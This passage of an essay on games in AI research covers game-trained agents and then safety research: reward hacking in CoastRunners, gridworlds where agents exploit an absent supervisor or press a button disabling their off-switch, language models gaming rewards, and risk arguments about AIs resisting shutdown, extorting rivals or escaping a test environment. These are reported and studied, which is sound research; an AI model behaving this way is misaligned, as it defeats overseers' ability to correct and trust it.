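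In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called the work an interesting result. He said that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from the picture alone is "hard mode".

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new world without human help, because Gemini generates tasks and checks whether the agent has completed them. Universe had needed a similar way to check success, since most of its Flash games came without a reward.

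It is hard to say how much of this counts as transfer between games. Even if the agent has never played a game, Gemini's training data may contain guides, reviews and player discussions of it. XLand's test tasks avoided this problem because a program generated them. SIMA 2 shows that an agent with a great deal of knowledge from elsewhere can play an unfamiliar game, but it is much weaker evidence of what practice in other games contributed.

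The clearest return to Universe's plan is the computer-using agent, which looks at a screen and operates ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. Developers start from a language model, as Karpathy told Patel, but train it in the familiar loop. The agent sees a web page or a program's output, chooses a click or a command, and receives a reward if it completes the task correctly, for instance if a corrected program passes its tests.

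Some arithmetic shows why the starting point matters so much. An agent that clicks at random on a Universe screen has about 1 chance in 300 billion of hitting five small buttons in the right order. Suppose that a language model, which can read the labels, picks the right button 80% of the time:

0.8⁵ = 0.33

The model succeeds on one try in three before any RL. This is close to the success rate from which an agent can learn most, according to the self-play formula p(1 − p). Even a poor model that gets each step right half the time would succeed once in 32 tries, which is frequent enough for it to begin learning.

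### Prediction as a source of new worlds

Leibo's group complained in 2019 that people had to build every new training world by hand. In 2025 DeepMind addressed this with Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a written description. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), a user can move around in the world in real time, at 24 frames a second, and it stays consistent for a few minutes. The user can also change the world while in it by writing further instructions.

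Genie 3 is a world model, which predicts how an environment will change and how an agent's actions will affect it. LeCun had wanted agents to contain such a model as a simulator for planning, but DeepMind presented Genie 3 mainly as a place to train agents. *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a keynote at the machine-learning conference, calls world models a stepping stone to AGI because they allow "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". Parker-Holder and Fruchter traced the work back to the lab's decade of research on simulated environments, so DeepMind itself saw it as continuing its earlier effort to reach AGI through such environments, although a predictive model now generated them.

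An agent can make only limited use of Genie 3's "unlimited" variety. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* listed the technical limits at launch: agents could perform only some kinds of action, sessions lasted minutes, and simulating several agents together was unreliable. The last of these limits rules out most of what Sutskever had hoped for from competition. A few minutes would be enough for one of AdA's tasks, but AdA practised for the equivalent of 420 years. A world that runs at 24 frames a second could supply that much practice only through thousands of copies running at once, each requiring a large model to draw every frame. Universe was also limited by running in real time.

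A world model can also be inaccurate, because its rules are its own predictions, unlike the exact rules of XLand. If it wrongly predicts that a wall gives way after three pushes, an agent trained in it will learn to push walls.

### The case for experience

Some of the people behind the original bet on games and simulated environments expect that approach to become important again. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo paper, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, argued that experience will again become the main source of ability. By experience they mean data that an agent produces by acting and seeing what happens. They think human text can take a system only so far beyond what people already know.

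A year earlier, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) had given an example of this limit in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. Most of them, including Leibo, worked at DeepMind. They argued that an algorithm trained on everything people had written before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which helped to start quantum physics. Nothing in the data pointed to that result, so somebody had to do the experiment. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck in AI was moving from absorbing data to generating new data.

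They also explained why RL had not already solved this. A simulated agent can produce unlimited data, but in a small, unchanging world it ends up repeating the same actions, and its experience stops containing anything new. Competition only delays this, because as players in a two-sided contest improve, the strategies worth using narrow to a few that beat one another in a cycle. A language model trained carelessly on its own output has a related problem, in that rare cases disappear from the data. The group proposed a richer society of agents, in which competition, cooperation and learning from others reinforce one another as they have in human culture, but admitted that existing multi-agent algorithms had not achieved this.

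In the interview with Patel, Karpathy replied to Sutton that learning from experience works in practice because pretraining comes first. He said an algorithm that could learn everything from scratch would be wonderful, but he was not sure one exists, and he doubted that even people are an example. He thought humans use reinforcement learning mostly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems.

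Silver and Sutton made a claim about where further progress will come from, and Karpathy made one about what has to be in place beforehand, so they could both be right. Training on text would get an agent to the point where reward becomes useful, and learning from reward would then take it further. AlphaGo was trained in a similar order, first on human games and then by reinforcement learning. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also pointed out that human culture generated the text on which the best models train. Pretraining can therefore count as learning from experience that other people had and wrote down.

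The main disagreement is over whether an agent could do without that record. The answer depends partly on what pretraining provides. Karpathy told Patel that it gives a network both knowledge and the ability to pick up patterns on the spot. He hoped researchers would find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the rest, which he calls the "cognitive core". AdA acquired a fast way of learning through reward alone, so simulated worlds might also supply that ability, if it is the valuable part. But training on coloured shapes will not help if an agent mainly needs to know what a date, an invoice or a refund is.

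### What would settle the question

A general agent trained without any human text would confirm the original expectation that skill learned in games carries over to other tasks if it could learn tasks in software unlike anything in its training, and learn them faster than a beginner. AdA was trained without human text, but it was trained and tested only in XLand. SIMA 2 works in many worlds, but it was built on Gemini, which was trained on human text.

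A controlled comparison would be more practical. Researchers could take two copies of one network, pretrain the first on text and leave the second with random weights, then train both by RL in the same wide range of environments. The second copy should get extra RL to match the computing power spent on pretraining the first. The tests should include both office work, where words carry most of the meaning, and games with rules invented by a program, as in AdA's hidden-rule tasks, because no text could have contained the answers. If the pretrained copy did better only at the office work, pretraining would seem mainly to supply facts. If it also did much better at the invented games, it would have learned something general about solving problems from text that the other copy had not learned from simulation.

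The closest thing to such an experiment is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without the human games that AlphaGo had started from. But Go is easy to simulate and score. In tasks without those advantages, a network with random weights may never earn its first reward, and a lab that wants a useful product has little reason to pay to find out whether it would.

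## How games became the test bed of AI safety research

Researchers at the labs also used games to study how learning agents go wrong. Until 2016, much of the public debate about dangerous AI concerned superintelligent machines, which nobody could experiment on. Game-playing agents already existed and had explicit goals, and researchers could measure how far their behaviour departed from what the designers had wanted.

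### A cleaning robot with five problems

In June of that year, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that researchers could study AI accidents without speculating about superintelligence. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from an AI system's poor design. The group, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, illustrated five research problems with the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

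| Problem | What the robot might do | What the problem presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean | An objective that leaves out the vase, and a system that acts on the room |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera, if it earns reward for seeing no mess | A measure of success that the system maximises |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because nobody can check every decision | A true objective that is too costly to check often |
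| Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket to see what happens | An agent that learns by trying things |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | A difference between training and use |

Amodei and colleagues wrote that some of these problems make sense only in RL. Safe exploration is the clearest case, since a network that learns from a fixed set of photographs never tries anything out. Reward hacking can also arise in other methods that maximise a measure. They cited an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design a circuit that keeps time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Oversight and distributional shift also matter in supervised learning, and the experiment they proposed for distributional shift used a speech recogniser.

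But they expected more accidents mostly because of agents. RL was improving, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were acting with less human control. They thought a system that only makes recommendations to people could do relatively little harm.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sought general solutions to side effects because a robot's designer can subtract points for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. Penalising every change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

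Reward hacking often follows from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if its designer rewards it for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

Amodei and colleagues suggested testing remedies on small problems first, such as a toy room full of randomly placed vases or an Atari agent that could ask for its score only now and then. Within a year and a half, OpenAI and DeepMind had run experiments much like these. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called Amodei and colleagues' paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to explain safety problems.

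### CoastRunners

The best-known case of reward hacking came from OpenAI's Universe, in the month of its release. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with a good race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

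The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, returning each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the course. Those players were presumably trying to win the race, so the figure doesn't show that the agent was better than people at collecting points.

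OpenAI had adopted an existing score as the reward. The score worked well for people, because they already know what a race is, but it was faulty as the agent's only guide.

Looping can earn more points than finishing. In a hypothetical example, the course has 20 targets worth 10 points each, spaced evenly along a 60-second route. Crossing the finish line ends the game and earns nothing. The lagoon is 10 seconds from the start, and each 10-second circle there earns 30 points.

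Finishing the race: 20 × 10 = 200 points

Looping for two minutes: 11 × 30 = 330 points

Looping for five minutes: 29 × 30 = 870 points

An agent that discounts later rewards may still prefer to race. If the game lasts for as long as the boat keeps circling, the returns depend on the discount factor γ, applied here once per second:

| γ | How far the agent looks ahead | Return from racing | Return from looping |
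|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 10 seconds | 27 | 6 |
| 0.99 | About 100 seconds | 148 | 257 |
| 0.999 | About 1,000 seconds | 194 | 2,954 |

The most short-sighted agent races, because the targets on the course come sooner. The other two do better by looping. A 200-point bonus for finishing would make the agent with γ = 0.99 race, but the agent with γ = 0.999 would need more than 2,900 points. The flaw in the score is therefore harder to fix when the agent plans further ahead.

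OpenAI proposed several remedies. An agent could imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its behaviour. It could also train on many racing games and infer that the goal is to finish, the kind of transfer Universe was supposed to produce. OpenAI warned that such an inference could be wrong. An agent might learn from many games that leaving the road does little harm, and then leave the road where doing so would be dangerous.

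The example probably spread so widely because a short video shows the problem clearly and because the researchers had not put the flaw there deliberately. Some details changed in later accounts. The AI Incident Database classes it as a failure after deployment, though it happened in an internal experiment. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a textbook, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI's post shows a web game.

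Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retold the story in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post, and blamed a shaping reward, meaning extra points that designers add to guide an agent towards a distant goal. By OpenAI's account, however, the targets were part of the game's own scoring. If so, avoiding badly chosen extra rewards would not have prevented the failure, and any ready-made measure could cause the same problem.

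### Replacing the score with human judgement

Six months after the CoastRunners post, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the idea of using human ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, hid the score from the agent and trained a second network, the reward model, to estimate what people wanted. Three processes ran side by side:

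1. The agent acted in its environment, and RL adjusted its policy to collect more of the reward that the model predicted.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip or called them equal.
3. Supervised learning adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices people had made so far.

The model turns a difference in predicted reward into a probability:

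P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person picks clip 1. If the person picks clip 2, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. The gap between two players' chess ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other. People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

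With 700 human comparisons per task, agents came close to matching ordinary RL on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro it did better than A3C trained on the real score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, but people gave the agent credit for getting close.

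Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. No score existed for this behaviour. It is unclear how anyone would write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can recognise one. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

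Learning a reward from human comparisons removed the need to write one by hand, but the agent still maximised an imperfect estimate. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early play and captured only part of the goal. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped. Human judges could also be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated hand, but learned to hold the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

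*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) extended the method by giving agents recordings of human play at the start and then collecting comparisons during training. Developers later applied the technique to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers aligned large language models this way.

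### Gridworlds with a hidden score

In CoastRunners, researchers noticed the problem by watching the agent play. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of tiny environments to measure such problems, using two scores. The agent sees the ordinary reward and maximises it. The second score, the performance function, measures what the designers really want, and the agent never sees it.

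Each world is a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells, and the agent can move left, right, up or down. It loses one point for most moves and usually gains 50 for reaching the goal. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C (a variant of A3C) and Rainbow (an improved DQN), for a million steps in each world.

In the first group of worlds, the visible reward differs from the hidden score. Leike and colleagues called these specification problems.

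| World | The catch | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away |
| Boat race | The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile the right way | Both moved back and forth instead of racing |
| Tomato watering | With a bucket on its head, the agent sees every plant as watered | Both used the bucket |
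| Side effects | The short route pushes a box where the agent can't move it back | Both ignored the box's position |
| Off-switch | A button disables the mechanism that can interrupt the agent | A2C pressed the button; Rainbow did not |

In the boat race, an agent that steps on and off one arrow tile for 100 moves gets a reward of 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points, the same as it would get by driving around the track. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to race, although it doesn't favor looping as the score in CoastRunners did. Only the hidden score, which counts clockwise progress, differs between the two behaviors.

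In the remaining worlds the two scores are identical, and the challenge is to score well. After training, DeepMind moved the edge of a lava lake by one cell. Both agents then behaved erratically, sometimes running straight into the lava, and their average scores fell to −72.5 and −78.5. On an island where water destroyed the robot, both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Another world offered a flask of whisky that was worth 5 points but made most later moves random. Rainbow drank it, while a version of Rainbow with a different learning rule avoided it. In the last world, an opponent guessed where the agent would look and hid the reward elsewhere. A2C did well by choosing at random, but Rainbow became too predictable.

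DeepMind judged the agents in the specification problems by a score hidden from them, which can seem unfair. Leike and colleagues conceded that the agents were bound to fail, since nothing in their design dealt with a wrong reward. They defended the tests on the grounds that real designers also write faulty rewards, and that people want an agent to follow the spirit of an instruction. They also thought specification problems deserved priority, because an agent that falls into lava loses reward and so has an incentive to improve, which is missing when it profits from a mistake in the reward.

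The results therefore don't show that RL agents are surprisingly unsafe. The gridworlds were more useful for testing remedies, because researchers could measure whether a new method raised the hidden score. Leike and colleagues added that passing such tests could never prove an agent safe.

### The list of specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the gridworlds, published a list in 2018 of systems that had met their stated objective without doing what their designers wanted. By 2020 the list had about 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for raising the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid.

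Krakovna and colleagues compared the upturned block with AlphaGo's move 37. Both solutions were unexpected, but only AlphaGo's stated objective matched what its designers wanted. They argued that better algorithms make careful specification more important, because a stronger agent can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss. The invented boat race above works in the same way.

The list shows that the problem is widespread, since the cases come from many teams and kinds of task. It can't be used to estimate how often training goes wrong, because nobody collected the cases in which an agent did what its designer intended.

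### What the set-up took for granted

By borrowing the games set-up, safety researchers also took on a particular picture of an AI system:

- The goal is a number that comes from outside the agent. A designer writes it, or people's choices shape it.
- There is one learning agent. Leike and colleagues left out most problems with several agents because they were hard to build as gridworlds, although Sutskever expected AGI to emerge from a whole society of agents.
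- Training comes first and real use later, so a typical danger is that the system will behave differently once it leaves the simulator.
- The agent begins with no idea of what people want. The cleaning robot has no reason to care about a vase until someone adds it to the objective.

The strongest objection to the toy cases is that they assume an ignorant agent. The gridworld agents started from random networks, whereas a system trained on text has learned about races, vases and tomatoes and can explain why putting a bucket on the head does not water a plant. Leike and colleagues themselves asked how a gridworld agent could know that the bucket was a cheat and not a clever sprinkler. Its failure may therefore reveal little about a system that does know. Leike has since said that agents trained in something like Universe might have become very capable without understanding language or what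 people care about, and he counts it as good news for safety that language models understand both.

The reply is that a faulty reward causes trouble even when the agent understands the task. An agent that understood boat racing perfectly would still score more by staying in the lagoon than by racing, and RL strengthens whatever behaviour scores more. Knowing what people want may affect which behaviours a model tries first, but it does not change which ones earn reward.

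Researchers have since tested language models in the gridworlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented each grid as text without explaining its purpose, and used RL to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training in the absent-supervisor world, the largest model earned about 40 points of visible reward but only about 25 on the hidden score. A gap of about 15 points would result if the model took the shortcut in every unsupervised game, since half the games have no supervisor and each shortcut lowers the hidden score by 30 points.

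This supports the reply, but their boat race is weaker evidence. The trained models went back and forth on one tile for about 22 points, fewer than the 24 that a larger model without this training scored by driving proper laps. Çağatan and Zhao think the trained models settled on the first thing that worked and never discovered the laps.

The experiment also gave the models little chance to use what they knew about human wishes, because a grid of letters doesn't show what a supervisor or a race is for. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reduces this problem by placing the same dangers in realistic jobs, such as moving a database, though it too leaves out what makes an action dangerous. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22, so part of the original failure came from not knowing the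 goal. They did not then train that model on the race, so it is unknown whether RL would have undone the improvement.

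## Whether the labs' bets or older theory shaped the risk writers' picture of AGI

While the labs trained agents in games, a small group of researchers and essayists argued that AGI could be catastrophic. Many of them pictured it much as the labs did, as one system that learns from reward and pursues a goal. They may have taken this picture from the Atari agents and AlphaGo, or theory may have led them to it before those programs existed. They may also never have settled on a single picture. The dates of their writings help decide between these explanations, though the answer differs for different parts of the picture.

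### Goal-seeking machines before the game platforms

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, two years before DeepMind existed. He began with a robot built only to play chess, and argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources at other people's expense. Nobody has to program these behaviours. A robot can win more games if it keeps running, so a machine that picks the plan with the most expected wins will favour plans that keep it running. The same reasoning works for almost any goal and does not depend on neural networks or on how the machine was trained.

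The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that a machine could combine high intelligence with almost any final goal, and that the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, would be useful to machines with very different goals. The 2012 paper came out before DeepMind's first Atari paper, but the book came out after it, so the book's date alone can't show that Bostrom worked independently of the labs.

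Older theory also contained reward. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, who later wrote *Universal Intelligence* with Legg, described an ideal agent named AIXI. At each step AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward:

value of action a = Σ 2^(−length of program q) · (total reward after a, if q is the true environment)

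Suppose two programs fit the observations, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or shares of 80% and 20%. Opening the left door earns 1 point if the short program is true, opening the right door earns 10 if the long one is, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 points for the left door and 2 for the right, so AIXI opens the right one. By the same calculation, AIXI would seize control of whatever delivers its reward if it expected that to yield the highest total.

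No computer can run AIXI, because it sums over infinitely many programs. But the theory describes a reinforcement learning agent and places it outside its environment, just as an Atari agent sits outside the game. Bostrom also discussed reinforcement learning by name in 2014, using the example of a program that learns backgammon. He described a reinforcement learning agent's final goal as "to maximize future reward".

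Theory and the labs are hard to treat as separate influences. Legg had been Hutter's doctoral student before he co-founded DeepMind, and DeepMind's Atari papers cited the definition of intelligence that he and Hutter had written together. A risk writer who imagined a reward-maximising agent in 2016 could have got the idea from Hutter directly or through DeepMind. The risk writers also influenced the labs. Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog early in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

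### Christiano on AGI without new ideas

The clearest sign of the labs' influence is Paul Christiano's November 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*. Earlier that year he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and colleagues from Google and OpenAI.

Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Researchers would build it by running known methods on a much larger scale. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely of those methods to produce it, because the others would need new ideas to go beyond human performance. He wrote that it was easy to imagine such a system playing games with superhuman skill and flexibility, but much harder to see how anyone would train one to pursue human values.

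Christiano's example of the danger was a company run by a reinforcement learning system that maximises profit. The system might begin by making cheaper goods and go on to influence governments or extort rivals. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and reward signal, but he saw no ready way to keep it working for them once it became more powerful than its owners and the police. He also doubted that people could keep such systems weak, since anyone who broke an agreement to do so would gain an advantage.

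Half of this argument is old, since a system that acquires power to make a profit resembles Omohundro's chess robot. Christiano added an account of how somebody would build such a system, relying on what reinforcement learning could already do.

However, his claim was much weaker than a forecast that AGI would come from deep RL. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and said that if it happened, RL was the most likely method. If "most likely" means better than even, the two statements imply only that the chance of AGI coming from RL was above 5%, though his own estimate may have been much higher.

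Christiano had other reasons to concentrate on it. He thought an hour of safety work might matter ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years, and that known methods were the likeliest route to an early arrival. Suppose AGI has a 15% chance of arriving that early, and count an hour's work as worth 10 points in that case and 1 point otherwise:

Early AGI: 0.15 × 10 = 1.5

Later AGI: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

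Nearly two thirds of the expected value then comes from the less likely case. He added that a concrete model makes research easier, and that researchers would gain little by waiting to learn the right design. If the most likely design has a 50% chance of being right, researchers who start on it now have the same chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance could at most double the value of their time. A researcher could accept all of this and study RL agents for years while still thinking that AGI would probably look different.

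### Hedging at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had studied idealised agents for years before it added machine learning to its programme. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced the new project and called it "plausible" that AGI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. The project's agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) required solutions to work for systems far more capable than existing ones, and ruled out any that relied on a system not knowing some fact it could discover. That requirement comes from the older theory, which always assumes that the machine is cleverer than its designers expect.

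MIRI also explained the danger without games. Its talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, given after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. A broom whose only goal is a full cauldron will keep pouring, because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The example involves no training, neural network or score.

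The new project began the year AlphaGo won, which fits the idea that the labs changed MIRI's expectations. But MIRI was considering an additional possibility without abandoning its earlier work, and many of its researchers thought nobody could make prosaic AGI safe. Christiano reported that they expected a safe design to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. They took deep learning seriously partly because it worried them, which doesn't show that they expected it to succeed.

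### Gwern on tools and agents

Others denied that AGI had to be an agent. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that it could be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to a person. Like an agent, a tool may calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but it only displays the result instead of carrying out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that tools should be the default picture of AGI.

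Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would win for two reasons. The economic reason is that a person who has to approve each decision slows the whole process. If h is the share of the time that the person takes and the software becomes s times faster, the process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, software that is ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. No software can make it more than twice as fast unless the person is removed. Gwern's examples were high-frequency trading, military drones, and chess contests in which people teamed up with computers and eventually contributed mainly mistakes.

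The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, and which problems to spend more time on, learns more from the same effort. A program trained only on recordings of experts seldom sees the disasters that experts avoid, so it may not know how to recover from one. A robot would find almost no successful grips in a collection of random arm movements, but an agent can repeat and refine whatever nearly worked. Gwern added a short proof that an agent can match any tool, and sometimes beat it, because the agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledged, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

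The labs supplied much of the evidence for this second reason. AlphaGo learned from human games as a tool might, and self-play then took it to a superhuman level. DQN learned to recognise the objects that mattered in a game without any labels. The economic reason would hold even if neither program had existed. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, makes a purely theoretical version of the claim and mentions no experiment. The post considers a tool that has to find the best plan for using its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan probably uses it as an agent.

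More recent defenders of the claim have replaced the games with other evidence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that systems trained to be more effective behave more like agents, but its example is a language model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Since defenders could keep the claim while changing all the examples, it probably wasn't based on the games in the first place.

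### What AlphaGo Zero showed about sudden jumps

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, had argued since 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the exchange as a book before most of the game platforms existed. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve its own design, which would make it better at making further improvements. Hanson expected ability to grow slowly as companies accumulated many special-purpose tools and much knowledge.

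AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, gave them a way to test their views. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that it counted against Hanson's position in several ways. DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the program played better without it. The new design was also simpler than the old one, whereas on Hanson's view progress should require more and more specialised parts. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

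Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could overtake everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, not whether progress in one narrow field could be fast. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at something, such as programs that sort lists, and he considered AlphaGo Zero one more. Most real problems still required complicated combinations of tools, so finding another simple one was weak evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough.

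AlphaGo Zero should change someone's mind only to the extent that the result was more likely under one view than under the other. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's view a 20% chance, and thought the result twice as likely if he was right, should raise that chance to 33%. Hanson thought the result about equally likely either way, which would leave it at 20%.

Yudkowsky had the better of the argument about Go itself, where human knowledge turned out to be dispensable. Hanson was right about breadth, and Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". The speed was also less remarkable than the headline figures suggest. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and took three days to become superhuman. Four TPUs were enough to play a match, but training took far more. DeepMind reported 4.9 million practice games in those three days, at about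 0.4 seconds of thinking per move. With 150 moves a game:

4,900,000 × 150 × 0.4 seconds = 294 million seconds, or more than nine years

DeepMind would have needed over a thousand machines playing at once to fit this into three days. That supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that few others could have copied the result, but it also means much of the sudden jump came from buying a large amount of computing power.

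The exchange is good evidence about influence because each man said what he had believed before. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. Bostrom had been similarly cautious in 2014, when he wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took two years. The labs' results therefore changed how fast the risk writers expected AI to improve, but the writers already believed that a jump was possible.

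Christiano drew a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero, and MIRI (2017) pointed its readers to both his comments and the debate. Before the program appeared, he had proposed training a safe AI by repeatedly combining copies of a weak system into a stronger one and then training a new system to imitate the result. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned to imitate the moves its own search had found, and the program's success showed that a loop of this kind could work.

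### What other AI researchers expected

Machine-learning researchers made forecasts too. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach particular milestones. The median researcher gave AI an even chance of beating the best StarCraft players within ten years, and the same chance of outscoring professional testers on every Atari game in that time. The median was 45 years for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

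If these researchers had expected a game-playing agent to develop directly into AGI, the two dates should have been closer together. A gap of more than three decades suggests that they saw games as one skill among many. The 45-year figure isn't very reliable, because researchers asked when AI would be able to do every job, instead of every task, gave a median of 122 years. But that answer widens the gap. The two game milestones were nearly complete by 2020, sooner than the researchers had expected.

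The survey shows that enthusiasm for games as a route to AGI was concentrated at a few labs, so risk writers could not simply have absorbed it from the field. They did follow the survey. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed AI Impacts' page on when researchers expected specific tasks to be automated, and promoted a new essay by Yudkowsky, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay argued that no event would convince everyone that AGI was near. On that view, a win at StarCraft would not convince everyone either.

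### Evolution, mazes and a goal that nobody wrote

The labs' influence is easier to see in the next generation of writing. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published in 2019, described a danger that Omohundro and Bostrom had not made central. Omohundro and Bostrom had mostly asked what a machine would do once its goal was fixed, whereas Hubinger and his colleagues asked where a trained network's goal comes from.

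Training searches through possible networks for one that does well on an objective, such as a reward. The network it finds may work by searching for plans that achieve a goal. That goal can differ from the training objective, because training only checks how the network behaves in the training environments. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. An agent that seeks exits and an agent that seeks green arrows will both get full reward. In a new maze with the arrow in a far corner, away from the exit, the arrow-seeking agent will skilfully find its way to the arrow. The designer wrote the reward correctly, so this failure differs from the one in CoastRunners, where the score itself was faulty.

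The paper's other main example was evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced people who care about food, sex and status, and who use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues used this to argue that an intelligence produced by training might not share its trainer's aim. Sutskever had also compared training with evolution, but as a reason to expect that competition would produce intelligence.

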